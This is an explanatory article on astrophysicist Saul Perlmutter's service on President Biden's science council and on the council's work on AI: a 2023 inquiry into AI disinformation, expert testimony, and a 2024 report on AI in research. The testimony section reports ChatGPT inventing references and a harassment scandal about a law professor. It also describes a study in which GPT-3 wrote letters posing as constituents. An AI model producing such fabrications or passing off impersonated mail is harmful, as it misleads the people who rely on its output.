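# Saul Perlmutter and the work on artificial intelligence of President Biden's science council

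## Perlmutter's place on the president's science council

Saul Perlmutter is an American astrophysicist who shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics. From September 2021 until President Biden left office in January 2025, he also sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee of outside experts. During that time the council took up artificial intelligence in public sessions, in two conversations with the president and in a report on AI in research. Perlmutter belonged to the group that drafted the report. His own share of the work is harder to establish because the council drafted in groups and voted as a body.

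The Nobel Prize was for the discovery that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Perlmutter co-founded the Supernova Cosmology Project, an international team that measured distant exploding stars and found them fainter, and so farther away, than they would be if gravity were slowing the expansion. He holds the Franklin W. and Karen Weber Dabby chair in physics at the University of California, Berkeley, and is a senior scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose newest supercomputer in 2021 was named after him. While on the council he directed the Berkeley Institute for Data Science. He had also taught undergraduates a course on scientific reasoning, *Sense and Sensibility and Science*, for more than a decade.

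### The appointment

The White House announced Perlmutter's appointment on 22 September 2021. *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors* (2021) lists thirty members, two of whom, Perlmutter and the biochemical engineer Frances Arnold, are Nobel laureates. Perlmutter's entry describes "an astrophysicist and cosmologist" who leads a science team for NASA's Roman Space Telescope and teaches courses "on scientific-style critical thinking for scientists and nonscientists alike". It does not mention AI, although the entries for two other members do: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, an AI researcher, and William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA, who invented hardware on which AI systems run. Judging by the announcement, Perlmutter joined the council as a physicist and teacher, and other members were its AI specialists.

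In *Saul Perlmutter and Inez Fung*, Berkeley Lab's announcement that day about its two appointees, Perlmutter said it was "more important than ever" for everyone to share an understanding of how science works and what it can do. He hoped his experience in research and education would help "with both the advising and the understanding of this advice".

The post carried no executive power. *Biden Names President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber, 2021) explains that members do not need Senate confirmation and that each new president forms a new council.

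### How the council worked

Biden set up this version of the council a week after taking office. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14007* (2021), members were to advise on science and technology policy and answer requests from the president or the president's science adviser. They received travel expenses but no pay. The council could also create ad hoc groups to assist it and give it "preliminary information". These groups therefore reported to the council and could not advise the president on their own.

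The order capped membership at 26, a limit Biden raised to 32 in September 2021. By March 2023 the council had 28 members. Four of the original 30 had left, including the first science adviser, Eric Lander, and two people had joined: Arati Prabhakar, Lander's successor, and Dennis Assanis, president of the University of Delaware. Prabhakar, a White House official, co-chaired the council with Arnold and the geophysicist Maria Zuber.

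PCAST's *Advancing Public Engagement with the Sciences* (2024), a set of slides prepared for a panel of particle physicists, describes how the council produces its reports. The slides are a version of a July 2023 talk, for which PCAST lists Perlmutter and the biologist Vicki Sato as the original presenters. According to the slides, a working group studies a topic, gathers information from people with a stake in it and writes a draft. The full council must then discuss the report in public and vote on whether to release it. Government agencies do not review or approve the text, because the recommendations must reflect the council's independent judgment. The council publishes all its reports except classified ones.

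PCAST spent little time on its reports in public. Its *Agenda* (2023) for 30 March set aside ten minutes to present a report on extreme weather and thirty to discuss it before the vote. A second report, on the public health workforce, got the same amount of time later that morning. In April 2024 the council met online for an hour to hear, discuss and approve its report on AI in research. This left hardly any time for redrafting, so most of the writing and debate must have happened earlier, in the working groups.

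All this limits the credit that any one member can receive. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), the minutes of the April 2024 meeting, records a unanimous vote but no roll call. Perlmutter spoke shortly before that vote, so it is safe to conclude that he supported the report. As a member of the working group, he also had a chance to shape the draft. Neither fact connects him with any particular recommendation or sentence.

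The ban on agency review kept departments from weakening drafts, so a reader can treat the recommendations as the council's own. But the working groups could still talk to the government. The group on public engagement, which Perlmutter co-led, consulted five federal bodies and six outside experts, any of whom may have supplied an idea that ended up in its letter.

### Two meetings with President Biden

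Biden discussed AI with the council twice in 2023. The first meeting was at the White House on 4 April, and the part open to the press lasted four minutes. In *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (Biden, 2023), the president said the group would discuss "the opportunities and the risks of artificial intelligence". He told technology companies to make sure their products were safe before releasing them, and called on Congress to pass a privacy law. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

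The rest of the meeting was private, Ambrose (2023) reported in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*. The available information about it comes from the White House and is general. An official told the trade publication MeriTalk that the meeting dealt with risks and opportunities for individuals, society and national security (*Biden’s Meeting With PCAST Keys on AI Tech*).

Perlmutter may well have been there, but his attendance is unconfirmed. Biden greeted only the three co-chairs by name, and no participant list for that day has been found. The closest evidence is from the council's in-person meeting in Washington five days earlier, on 30 March. The minutes of that meeting, which PCAST published in 2023, list Perlmutter along with all 27 other members, so the list may simply be the membership roll. Even if he did travel to Washington for that meeting, he may not have been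 at the White House the following Tuesday.

The record for the second meeting, on 27 September at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco, is much better. The White House gave reporters a list of 14 participants, half the council, that included Perlmutter. *Pool Reports of September 27, 2023* (Collins, 2023) passed on the list. Michael Collins of USA Today was the pool reporter, attending on behalf of the whole press corps. Collins described the president sitting at a U-shaped table "with 14 other people". Collins did not identify each of them, but the number matches the list, which is good evidence that the people on it came.

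The programme listed Prabhakar, Zuber and the president as the three speakers. Reporters entered at 12:06 p.m., Biden began to speak at 12:13, and the reporters had left by 12:22. The day's two topics were AI and access to health care. In *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (Biden, 2023), the president said that AI could transform research, warned of "profound risk if we don't do it well", and promised executive action that fall. He issued Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, 33 days later.

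Biden announced the plan for the order before the council's closed discussion began, so the idea cannot have come from that discussion. The discussion and the April meeting may have influenced details of the order, but the public evidence is not enough to tell whether they did. In April 2024, Prabhakar recalled that the council had met the president the year before to discuss how AI was transforming research, and that several White House actions had followed, ending in the order, but she did not credit the council with causing them.

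One member, the Berkeley atmospheric scientist Inez Fung, did talk afterwards about the closed part of the September meeting, telling the local television station KTVU that it had been "a very good conversation". In the station's report, *Biden pledges action on patient health, AI initiatives during Bay Area visit*, Fung said the president understood AI as the major scientific transformation of the time and had held meetings about its potential and its risks. Biden had also shown concern about wildfires and about firefighters' equipment. The station mentioned Perlmutter as one of three local professors on the council but did not quote him. He had an opportunity to speak to the president about AI that day, but it is not known whether he did.

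### Lists, minutes, reports and his own words

The evidence about Perlmutter consists of lists of names, meeting minutes, jointly written reports, and his own recorded words. These sources differ a good deal in what they can prove.

A list that names Perlmutter is good evidence that he held a position, but weaker evidence that he attended a meeting, and no evidence of what he did there. The council's minutes for March 2023, July 2023 and April 2024 all open with the same 28 members under the heading "Meeting participants". For 18–19 May 2023, PCAST used the heading "in attendance" and listed 27, leaving out Prabhakar, who was at a G7 meeting in Japan. The May list is therefore a record of attendance, and it includes Perlmutter. The other lists may not record who attended, but this hardly matters for July 2023 and April 2024, since he is listed as a presenter at one meeting and spoke at the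 other. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), the slide presentation that names the ten members of the AI working group, has "April 23, 2023" on its title slide. That date is a year too early, and would put the group's finished report before the executive order that requested it.

Minutes are better evidence of participation, because they identify speakers and summarise their remarks. The three co-chairs certified the April 2024 minutes as accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. But the minutes are a hasty paraphrase, with Horvitz's name misspelled in several places and an unfilled template line for the date on most pages. They are reliable for the gist of what Perlmutter said and roughly when he said it, but not for his exact words. A member's silence in a public meeting is also weak evidence that they did not contribute, because much of the work took place outside it.

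A joint report is the best evidence of what the council wanted the president to do but a poor guide to any individual's part in it, so it helps to know who led the group. Perlmutter was one of three co-leads for the public engagement letter, so it is reasonable to give him a substantial share of the credit for it. The mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene led the group behind the AI report, and Perlmutter was one of its eight other members.

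Perlmutter's statements, talks and articles are the only direct evidence of what he thought. They cannot show that his colleagues agreed, or that he put a given idea into a report. If a passage in a council report resembles something he said in a lecture, he may have brought the idea to the group, but he may equally have picked it up there, or both may have drawn on a view that was common among scientists at the time. A remark he made before the group began its work is somewhat better evidence of influence than one he made afterwards.

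### Timeline, 2021–2025

- 27 January 2021: Biden signs Executive Order 14007, which establishes the council.
- 22 September 2021: The White House announces Perlmutter's appointment.
- 28–29 September 2021: The council holds its first meeting.
- 20 January 2022: The council meets the president. Biden (2022), in *Remarks by President Biden Before Meeting with the President’s Council of Advisors*, mentions public health, climate change and innovation among its subjects.
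- 4 April 2023: Biden and the council discuss AI at the White House. Perlmutter's attendance is unconfirmed.
- 19 May 2023: The council holds public sessions on AI in science and AI's effects on society. Perlmutter is on the attendance list for the two-day meeting.
- 27–28 July 2023: The council considers the public engagement letter, which it issues in August.
- 27 September 2023: Biden meets 14 members in San Francisco, Perlmutter among them according to the White House list.
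- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which asks the council for a report on AI in research.
- 23 April 2024: The council unanimously approves that report.
- 7 October 2024: Frances Colón resigns, according to PCAST's *Roster*, which leaves 27 members. Perlmutter remains.
- 10 January 2025: The council holds its final meeting. Zhang (2025), in *Biden’s PCAST Offers Parting Ideas on S&T Opportunities*, also reports a farewell letter to the president a few days later.
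- 20 January 2025: Biden's term ends. Three days later, by the date that the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) gives, President Trump revokes the order that had established the council.

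## The 2023 working group and its public session on AI and disinformation

On 13 May 2023, less than six weeks after its first meeting with Biden about AI, the council announced a working group on generative AI, which learns from large data sets and produces text, images, video or other output from a prompt. The group had nine members, with Greene and Tao as co-leads. The other members were Perlmutter, Dally, Horvitz, the economist Jon Levin, the computer scientist and biologist William Press, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD and Phil Venables of Google Cloud. Four of the nine worked for companies that sold AI or the chips it runs on.

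The group's stated purpose was broad. It would assess the opportunities and risks of generative AI and make recommendations to the president. But the five questions it put to the public were all about trust and deception:

- How can people find trustworthy information, and be certain that a picture or recording comes from its claimed source?
- How should society deal with malicious actors who use AI to manipulate what citizens believe?
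- What technologies, policies and infrastructure could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation?
- What would stop AI-generated noise from drowning out citizens' contact with their elected representatives?
- How can everyone, leaders included, learn to recognise AI-generated misinformation, impersonation and manipulation?

The working group deliberately started with disinformation. In a version of the call for public input reposted on the forum LessWrong as *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input*, Tao wrote that the group's "initial focus" was how to "detect, counteract, and mitigate" AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes without sacrificing free speech or the public's access to elected officials. Requests for input on other aspects of generative AI might follow.

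The question about learning to recognise misinformation is close to what Perlmutter teaches in his Berkeley course on scientific reasoning. He may have suggested it, but any of the nine could have, and no known document credits him.

### The session of 19 May

Six days after the announcement, the council met in San Diego and heard from six outside experts, who joined by video. This was the only one of the six public meetings on PCAST's list for 2023 that had sessions on AI. PCAST's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Agenda* (2023) lists two ninety-minute panels, one on AI in science and one on AI's effects on society.

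The science panel had little to do with the five questions, but it was a better guide to what the group eventually wrote. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and NVIDIA, described weather forecasts that ran about 45,000 times faster than existing models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented AlphaFold, which had predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford reported that language models had raised the productivity of contact-centre workers by 14 per cent on average, but warned that AI was already amplifying human biases. According to PCAST's minutes, weather forecasting and AlphaFold both came up again in April 2024, when Tao presented the council's report on AI in research.

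On the society panel, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan of the University of Chicago spoke about AI errors. He had asked ChatGPT for the easiest way to share its output with friends, and one of its suggestions was to send them the browser window's address, which does not work. According to PCAST's published minutes, he also described references to articles that never existed and a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT had invented about a law professor.

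Falsehoods like these were hard to eliminate, and nobody had a good way to measure them. Researchers can count a conventional supervised system's mistakes because it has a defined task, such as labelling photographs. But a chatbot writes verse, cancels subscriptions and drafts code through a single interface. In *Generative AI and Society*, Mullainathan (2023) told the council, "We do not even know what the task is." He asked for research on how to evaluate such models and explain their failures, and for more innovators with motives other than profit.

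Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, spent much of his talk on jobs. He argued that since about 1980 digital technology had automated people's work without creating enough new tasks for them, and that AI seemed to be heading the same way. He also described how errors could reinforce themselves. *Rethinking AI* (Acemoglu, 2023) gives the example of someone asking a language model whether a policy is effective. The model answers no, and people repeat the answer on social media. Developers then train the next model on those posts, which it treats as evidence that the policy is failing.

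This is a hard case for an inquiry into disinformation, because everyone in the chain may be acting in good faith. Proving that the posts came from real people would not help, because they did come from real people. The working group had asked mostly about malicious actors and forged sources, while both economists described falsehoods that can arise without anyone trying to deceive.

Acemoglu wanted models to be "legible". They would attach reliability scores and sources to their answers, let users question their reasoning, and learn from smaller amounts of better data. Two models might also check each other. He did not think models at the time could produce such scores, and he thought any scores would be unreliable unless people knew where the underlying information came from.

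### An experiment with letters to legislators

The work of Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, was the closest to the group's concerns. She had run a field experiment to test whether AI-written letters could pass as mail from constituents.

Astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, was not new. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, received 21.7 million public comments on its rules for internet providers. Only 6 per cent were unique, and the duplication exposed the astroturfing campaigns. A language model can word every message differently, which would make such campaigns much harder to spot.

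In 2020 Kreps and her colleague Douglas Kriner had students write a right-wing and a left-wing letter on each of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. They used these twelve letters to train GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had it write 100 new letters for each position. A program then sent out human and AI-written emails alternately. They explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that they treated a reply as a sign of credibility, because a busy legislator was unlikely to answer a clearly robotic message.

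Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 state legislators. The offices answered 17.3 per cent of the human-written emails and 15.4 per cent of the AI-written ones, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), Cornell's summary of their paper in *New Media & Society*. The gap was statistically significant but small. If half the emails were AI-written, they drew about 300 fewer replies than the human-written ones, out of some 5,300 replies in total.

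The two response rates were virtually identical on gun control and health. On education, the rate for the AI letters was slightly higher, though the difference could have been chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, legislators' response rate was about four percentage points lower for the AI letters.

The council's minutes wrongly list members of Congress among the recipients of the letters. Kreps and Kriner wrote only to state legislators. The minutes also mention only the letters on guns, health and schools, the three issues on which GPT-3 did as well as the students. The chart Kreps showed the council in *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation* (2023) covers all six issues, so the minute-taker probably left out the other three.

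The experiment is good evidence that AI letters could get past a legislator's staff, but much weaker evidence that they could change policy. More than four in five emails got no reply, whether a person or an AI had written them, and a reply does not mean that the legislator gave the issue more attention or changed a vote.

However, GPT-3 was already an old model by the time of the session, and its mistakes had helped some legislators recognize the letters it wrote. One letter came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. Others lacked the local details that a real constituent would mention. Kreps and Kriner expected these mistakes to become rarer as models improved, so the 2020 figures probably understate what a later model could do.

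### Acemoglu's pessimism and Kreps's remedies

Kreps suggested that legislators could rely less on the volume of mail and more on telephone calls and direct contact with constituents, although she acknowledged that AI could clone voices too. She also suggested that people could learn to recognise AI-written text, and that language models might help by picking out inauthentic messages and summarising the rest.

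A filter of this kind would reject some messages from real constituents, whose voices the working group wanted to protect. Kreps and Kriner cited research in which software identified machine-written text with close to 90 per cent accuracy. At that rate, the filter would misjudge about one message in ten.

Kreps thought the existing safeguards were insufficient but was sympathetic to the companies. ChatGPT had refused to write her an opinion piece supporting Russia's position on Ukraine, and she believed OpenAI was doing as good a job as possible. She had been one of its early academic collaborators, so she had seen its work closely but may also have judged it more favourably.

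Acemoglu was more pessimistic. He believed that better AI was possible but that the industry would not build it, because of how the industry was organised, the power of the largest companies and the field's attachment to machines that outperform people. In the minutes' paraphrase, he thought change would take "a significant regulatory shock".

Kreps and Acemoglu were partly talking about different problems. Kreps's measures would protect a legislator's inbox and could start at once, but they would do nothing about Acemoglu's feedback loop, in which real people repeat a model's mistakes. Acemoglu looked to changes in how companies design and train their models to address that loop. A committee of advisers could recommend those changes, but legislators' offices could not make them.

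After the talks, Zuber moderated a discussion between the speakers and the council. The minutes do not record the questions or who asked them. MIT (2023) advertised a recording of the panel on a web page about Acemoglu's appearance, but no copy has been found, and the council's own page for the meeting offers slides and minutes but no video. It is therefore unknown whether Perlmutter, who attended, asked anything. The members also privately discussed the main points of the public sessions and their April meeting with the president, but the minutes give no details.

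### What the public sent in

The council asked for written submissions of no more than five pages, with practical ideas, by 1 August. COSSA's *PCAST Discusses AI Implications* (2023), a newsletter for social scientists, gave the deadline as 31 December, so the council may have extended it. Several organisations responded by 1 August. Public Citizen's *Comments to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023) answered all five questions and described "very serious threats to democratic integrity".

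Few of the organisations expected a technical fix to be enough. Public Knowledge (2023), a group that campaigns on technology policy, recommended technical tools, platform moderation, industry self-regulation and "highly targeted" rules. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, also wanted to combine policy, technology and education, but gave academic research a larger role. The Leadership Conference and ADL (2023) wrote to Greene and Tao from a civil rights perspective. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, wanted to keep equal opportunity and democratic participation at the centre of technology policy.

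The letters also raised a problem with content provenance, a verifiable record of an image or recording's origin and any changes to it. Such records are an obvious answer to the group's question about whether a piece of media is genuine. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, saw their value to newspapers and human rights monitors but opposed making them compulsory. CDT (2023) argued that a mandate would suppress lawful images by people who could not afford the tools, did not know about them or did not want to use them. Some photographers would also be in danger if others could trace their work to them.

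WITNESS (2023), which works on video and human rights, proposed addressing such risks in the design of the technology. It was already doing this as co-chair of a task force on threats and harms at the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which writes technical standards for these records. This approach might protect a photographer who chooses to use the tools, but it does not address CDT's worry about people who don't have them. Anyone recommending provenance would therefore still have had to decide whether its use should be voluntary.

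The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, criticized the consultation in a statement to the council on 14 May, the day after the announcement. It urged the council to make the comment process meaningful and to respond properly to the proposals it received. The council had said that it could not commit to answering every submission, though it might invite some contributors to present their ideas. CAIDP also objected to "balancing" innovation against harm, as the council had described its task. *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and Generative AI*, the page CAIDP set up to follow the working group, shows no reply.

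The complaint had some merit. Answering every letter would have been a lot to ask of unpaid advisers, but a published summary of the submissions, with reasons for accepting or rejecting the main proposals, would have addressed most of the complaint. No such summary is known.

### What became of the inquiry

The working group had promised recommendations to the president, but neither it nor the full council is known to have produced a letter, report or separate set of findings on disinformation. Members may have raised the subject when they met Biden that September, but there is no public record of it.

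The group's task changed that October, when Executive Order 14110 called for the report on AI in research. By the following April the group had dropped "Generative" from its name and gained a tenth member, John Banovetz of the manufacturer 3M. In the report, which the group drafted, PCAST left the authenticity of images and video to "other reports and actions" under the order, along with national security, labour markets, education and several other subjects. In the slides for the public presentation, PCAST said more bluntly that the effects of AI outside research were "beyond the scope of this report".

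The list of outside experts at the back of the report still reflects the earlier inquiry. At least five of the eighteen specialize in deepfakes or content provenance. Hany Farid of Berkeley studies manipulated images, and Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, has written about deepfakes. Andy Parsons ran Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative. Andrew Jenks of Microsoft and Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, also worked on provenance. Another expert on the list, Justin Vail, advised the president on democracy and civic participation.

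The council did not date these consultations. The group most likely spoke to at least some of the six in 2023, while disinformation was still its subject, and later credited them in its only report. They may also have helped with that report, which recommends research on tools for telling synthetic data from real data. But that recommendation is a small part of a long document and is unlikely to have required an adviser on democracy. There is no public record of what the six told the group or of Perlmutter's part in the conversations.

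The council's explanation for the change is reasonable but incomplete. The order had assigned the other subjects to other bodies, and a council report on them might have duplicated those bodies' work. But the request for one report did not prevent the council from writing another, and it already had expert advice and public submissions. It did not publicly explain why it didn't use them.

Under the order, federal agencies were to work with the Department of Commerce on content authentication. At a conference in December 2023, Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, said the aim was for every citizen to be able to know that an image or video published by the government is "the authentic material provided by their government" (Fortune, 2023). That would answer the working group's question about claimed sources, but only for official material. It would not help citizens judge videos from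 anyone else, or help legislators tell which letters came from constituents.

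## The April 2024 report on AI in research

Biden's request to the council takes up two sentences of Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) published on 1 November. He gave the council 180 days to report on the "potential role of AI" in research on "major societal and global challenges". The council also had to discuss what might hinder the effective use of AI in research, and which practices would make that use responsible. The request concerned only scientific research, not disinformation.

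The deadline fell on Saturday 27 April 2024. The council unanimously approved the report on Tuesday 23 April and released it on Monday 29 April, the date of the White House's *PCAST Releases Report on Supercharging Research* (2024). The ten-member working group therefore had less than six months to cover fields from chip design to medicine.

### The case for AI in science

The council began with four ways science advances: experiments, theory, computer simulation and, more recently, the search for patterns in large data sets. Experiments are slow and expensive, and there can be too many possible theories for people to examine. Simulations may need enormous computing power, and data may be incomplete or too messy for traditional methods. The council argued that AI could ease all these problems.

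When Tao presented the report, he sorted its examples into three groups. In materials science, drug discovery and chip design, AI picks out the candidates most worth testing. In weather forecasting, cell biology and cosmology, which is Perlmutter's field, it speeds up simulations. In social science and medicine, it lets researchers use data that older methods couldn't handle, such as social media posts and unstructured health records.

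Faster simulation would help climate scientists. A conventional climate model divides the Earth into a grid of millions of points and calculates what happens at each one over millions of time steps. According to PCAST, one of the most advanced models would need weeks on a supercomputer to produce a single possible version of the next ten years. Scientists can therefore do only a few runs, too few to learn much about the range of possible outcomes. An AI model trained on past observations and earlier simulations can approximate the result much faster, so scientists can explore many more possible futures.

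The report's most impressive figure comes from chip design. Each generation of chips needs a new library of thousands of standard components, which can take a manufacturer about 80 person-months to design. One AI tool cut that effort by a factor of more than a thousand. But chip design is a favourable case, because software can check whether a component obeys the design rules.

Materials discovery is harder. Superconductors carry electricity with little or no loss, but all the practical ones work only at very low temperatures. Nobody has been able to design a new one from theory, so researchers have found them largely by making and testing many combinations of elements. The council expected AI to help in three ways:

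- A model could learn patterns from data on existing materials, including how people made them and what properties they have.
- It could then predict how an untested material would perform, for example the temperature at which it would become superconducting, so that laboratories could skip the poor prospects.
- Adding information about manufacturing would rule out materials that nobody could produce in practice.

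As evidence of progress, the council cited a 2023 *Nature* paper in which Google DeepMind researchers used AI to design millions of new materials. Nearly half a million of these looked stable enough that a laboratory might be able to make them.

Greene, the working group's co-lead, works on correlated electron materials, a class that includes many superconductors. At the public meeting, Arnold asked how scientists would verify AI's suggestions in materials science. Greene answered that people had to be involved at every step. According to PCAST's minutes, she added that nobody in her field believed DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new materials.

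The remark was surprising from someone who had just presented the report, but it does not contradict the text. Stable materials can still be useless, and a long list of them gives a superconductor researcher more candidates without solving the harder problem of knowing which will superconduct. The council wrote that it expected future AI to pick out the materials with the desired properties, which implies that this step was still missing. Still, someone who read only the report would not have learned that specialists doubted its main example. Her remark is good evidence of her own scepticism but weaker evidence of what the rest of the field thought.

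Greene was exploring another approach, in which she would interview researchers with a record of successful hunches about new superconductors and then use AI to search the scientific literature for similar possibilities. Tao agreed that in this field laboratory experiments were "the final arbiter".

### Five findings and five recommendations

The council attached a recommendation to each of its findings.

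1. Many of the most powerful AI models were proprietary, so independent researchers could not check or adapt work that relied on them. The council recommended sharing models, data and computing power more widely, mainly through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a planned public supply of all three.
2. AI research needs high-quality data, and the federal government holds a great deal that scientists cannot easily use. The council wanted to give approved researchers more access, with safeguards such as anonymisation.
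3. AI creates opportunities for universities, companies and government laboratories to work together. Agencies should fund such projects, and may need to rethink how they deal with industry.
4. Without good benchmarks and validation, AI can produce unreliable results that damage a whole field. Funding agencies should consider requiring scientists who use AI to submit a plan that sets out the risks and explains who will supervise any automated steps.
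5. People and AI do better work together than either does alone. Agencies should encourage experiments with new ways of working, but should not try to automate as much as possible.

The council acknowledged trade-offs in its recommendations on data and collaboration. Declassified satellite images could improve predictions of wildfires, and health records could help make patients safer, but both are sensitive. The council listed several technical protections, such as adding random noise to the data or replacing it with synthetic records, but admitted that none could guarantee privacy. On collaboration, it warned that a company's commercial incentives might not match a project's public purpose.

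The fourth recommendation is more cautious in the report than it was at the meeting. According to the minutes, Greene said that agencies should require responsible-use plans, but in the report the council asked them only to "consider" doing so. This wording left more room for agencies that worried about paperwork, and the council suggested that agencies provide model plans to limit the burden.

At the meeting, members who had not been in the working group asked who would benefit. Andrea Goldsmith, an engineer at Princeton, pointed out that writing proposals for computing time is difficult and could put off the researchers NAIRR was meant to help. Tao replied that NAIRR might offer already trained scientific models that needed much less computing power, but he called this a longer-term goal. Assanis thought that AI would make it harder to attribute and verify work, and that both the science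 agencies and those for museums and the humanities would need guidance.

Press told a more optimistic story. He had asked a language model to write code to analyse census data, and then asked how he could tell whether the code introduced bias. The model wrote a second program to check the output of the first. Press concluded that AI tools could check themselves with "no pride of ownership", unlike a human author. However, a model that overlooks a source of bias when writing the code may overlook it again when writing the test. Greene had already told the meeting that scientists should verify AI's output externally, and Horvitz said that responsibility for using the tools well must rest with scientists. Near the end, Perlmutter spoke about teaching people to think clearly when they use such tools.

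### Paying for NAIRR

NAIRR was the most expensive item in the report. A federal task force had published a plan for it in January 2023, estimating that it would need about $500 million a year from the government for six years, plus in-kind contributions. When the council reported, the National Science Foundation (NSF) was running a small two-year pilot, but NAIRR had no dedicated funds. Tao told the council that the pilot depended on donated resources.

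Dally said that the United States led in AI research but risked losing its lead through underinvestment. He called it critical to authorise and fund NAIRR immediately, and noted that India had announced $1.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure. The report also cited Britain, which had committed £300 million to a similar resource for researchers.

Dally's employer, NVIDIA, was a partner in the pilot and might sell chips to a larger version, so he was not a neutral witness. AMD, which Lisa Su ran, might also sell chips to it. But the proposal did not start with them. A national commission had supported it in 2021, the task force had worked out the details, and members of Congress had introduced a bill to establish it in July 2023. The council also warned of an "AI monoculture" in which science would depend on a handful of suppliers, which was not an argument for buying from the largest of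 them.

### Finding 5 after the results of 2026

The report's description of what AI could do has aged worst. In explaining the fifth finding, PCAST wrote that AI tools were "still quite weak" at creativity, analysis and high-level strategic thinking. It expected human scientists to keep directing research even when better systems became available, and expert supervision of automated laboratories to remain essential "for decades to come". The continuing need for human scientists was a central message of the report, and McKenzie (2024), in *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*, also stressed that the council wanted AI to support human researchers without replacing them.

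On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* The computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

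"Quite weak" is not a fair description of AI's analytical ability now, even if it was in April 2024. The case for its creativity is a little less clear, because credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents may have started with an important idea from elsewhere, but they would still have had to turn it into a complete proof in less than four days.

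A second result fits the council's expectations better. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, released a proof of a stronger result, that the equations can blow up without any outside force. Tao wrote about the proof that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* The council had predicted that AI-assisted science would often do better, "in the near and medium term", than either unassisted or fully automated science. Two results in one area of mathematics cannot settle whether it was right, but they show that the prediction could still be right even though the council's description of AI's abilities is out of date.

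Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a proof without anyone building anything. Tao had made a similar point at the 2024 meeting, when he recommended combining AI with software that verifies mathematical arguments. A proposed superconductor still has to be tested in a laboratory, so progress may not come as quickly in materials science as in mathematics.

The council wrote that human scientists "will (and should)" continue to direct research. This is partly a forecast, which events can prove wrong, and partly a view about who ought to choose the questions and answer for the consequences, which no mathematical result can refute. But much of the council's argument for human direction relied on the weaknesses of AI, which now provide much less support for it.

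The report's discussion of responsible use contains a better argument. The council wrote that the priorities and values of the people AI-based policies would affect should help shape even the questions researchers ask. This would be just as true if AI were better than people at every step of the research. However, it supports giving the public more say rather than leaving scientists in charge.

### A new president and a new council

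President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he issued another order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, which explained how to carry out the revocation and gave officials 180 days to write a new AI action plan. Neither order cancelled the council's report, which had reached Biden nine months earlier and was never binding, but the president who had requested its recommendations was no longer in office.

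Trump also created a new council with the same name. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) provided for up to 24 members from industry, universities and government. Fourteen months later, on 25 March 2026, the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named the first thirteen, with the investor David Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as co-chairs.

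*White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that almost all of the thirteen appointees to President Trump's science council were current or former chief executives of large technology companies. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) reproduces the list and cites a count by *Scientific American* in which the physicist John Martinis was the only academic researcher. Perlmutter was not on the list, and Su was the only appointee who had served on the Biden AI working group that wrote the 2024 report.

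The new administration has its own programme for AI in science. In July 2026 Kratsios published *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to the president. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises the report's recommendations, which include moving support from "legacy institutions" to individual scientists and organising research around national missions. That month the government pledged $5 billion for AI in the research it supports, more than the six-year estimate for NAIRR. But *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios expected overall federal funding for research to fall in 2027.

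### NAIRR in 2026

NAIRR continued after the change of president. GovExec (2026) reported that the pilot, which was due to expire in January 2026, is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. By NSF's count, it has supported more than 800 research projects and attracted over 25 private-sector partners since 2024.

The main new element is an operations centre, for which NSF invited bids in September 2025 in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). A year later, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the operations centre with a partner in Texas, according to Bruch (2026). The operations centre will run the national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing power and data.

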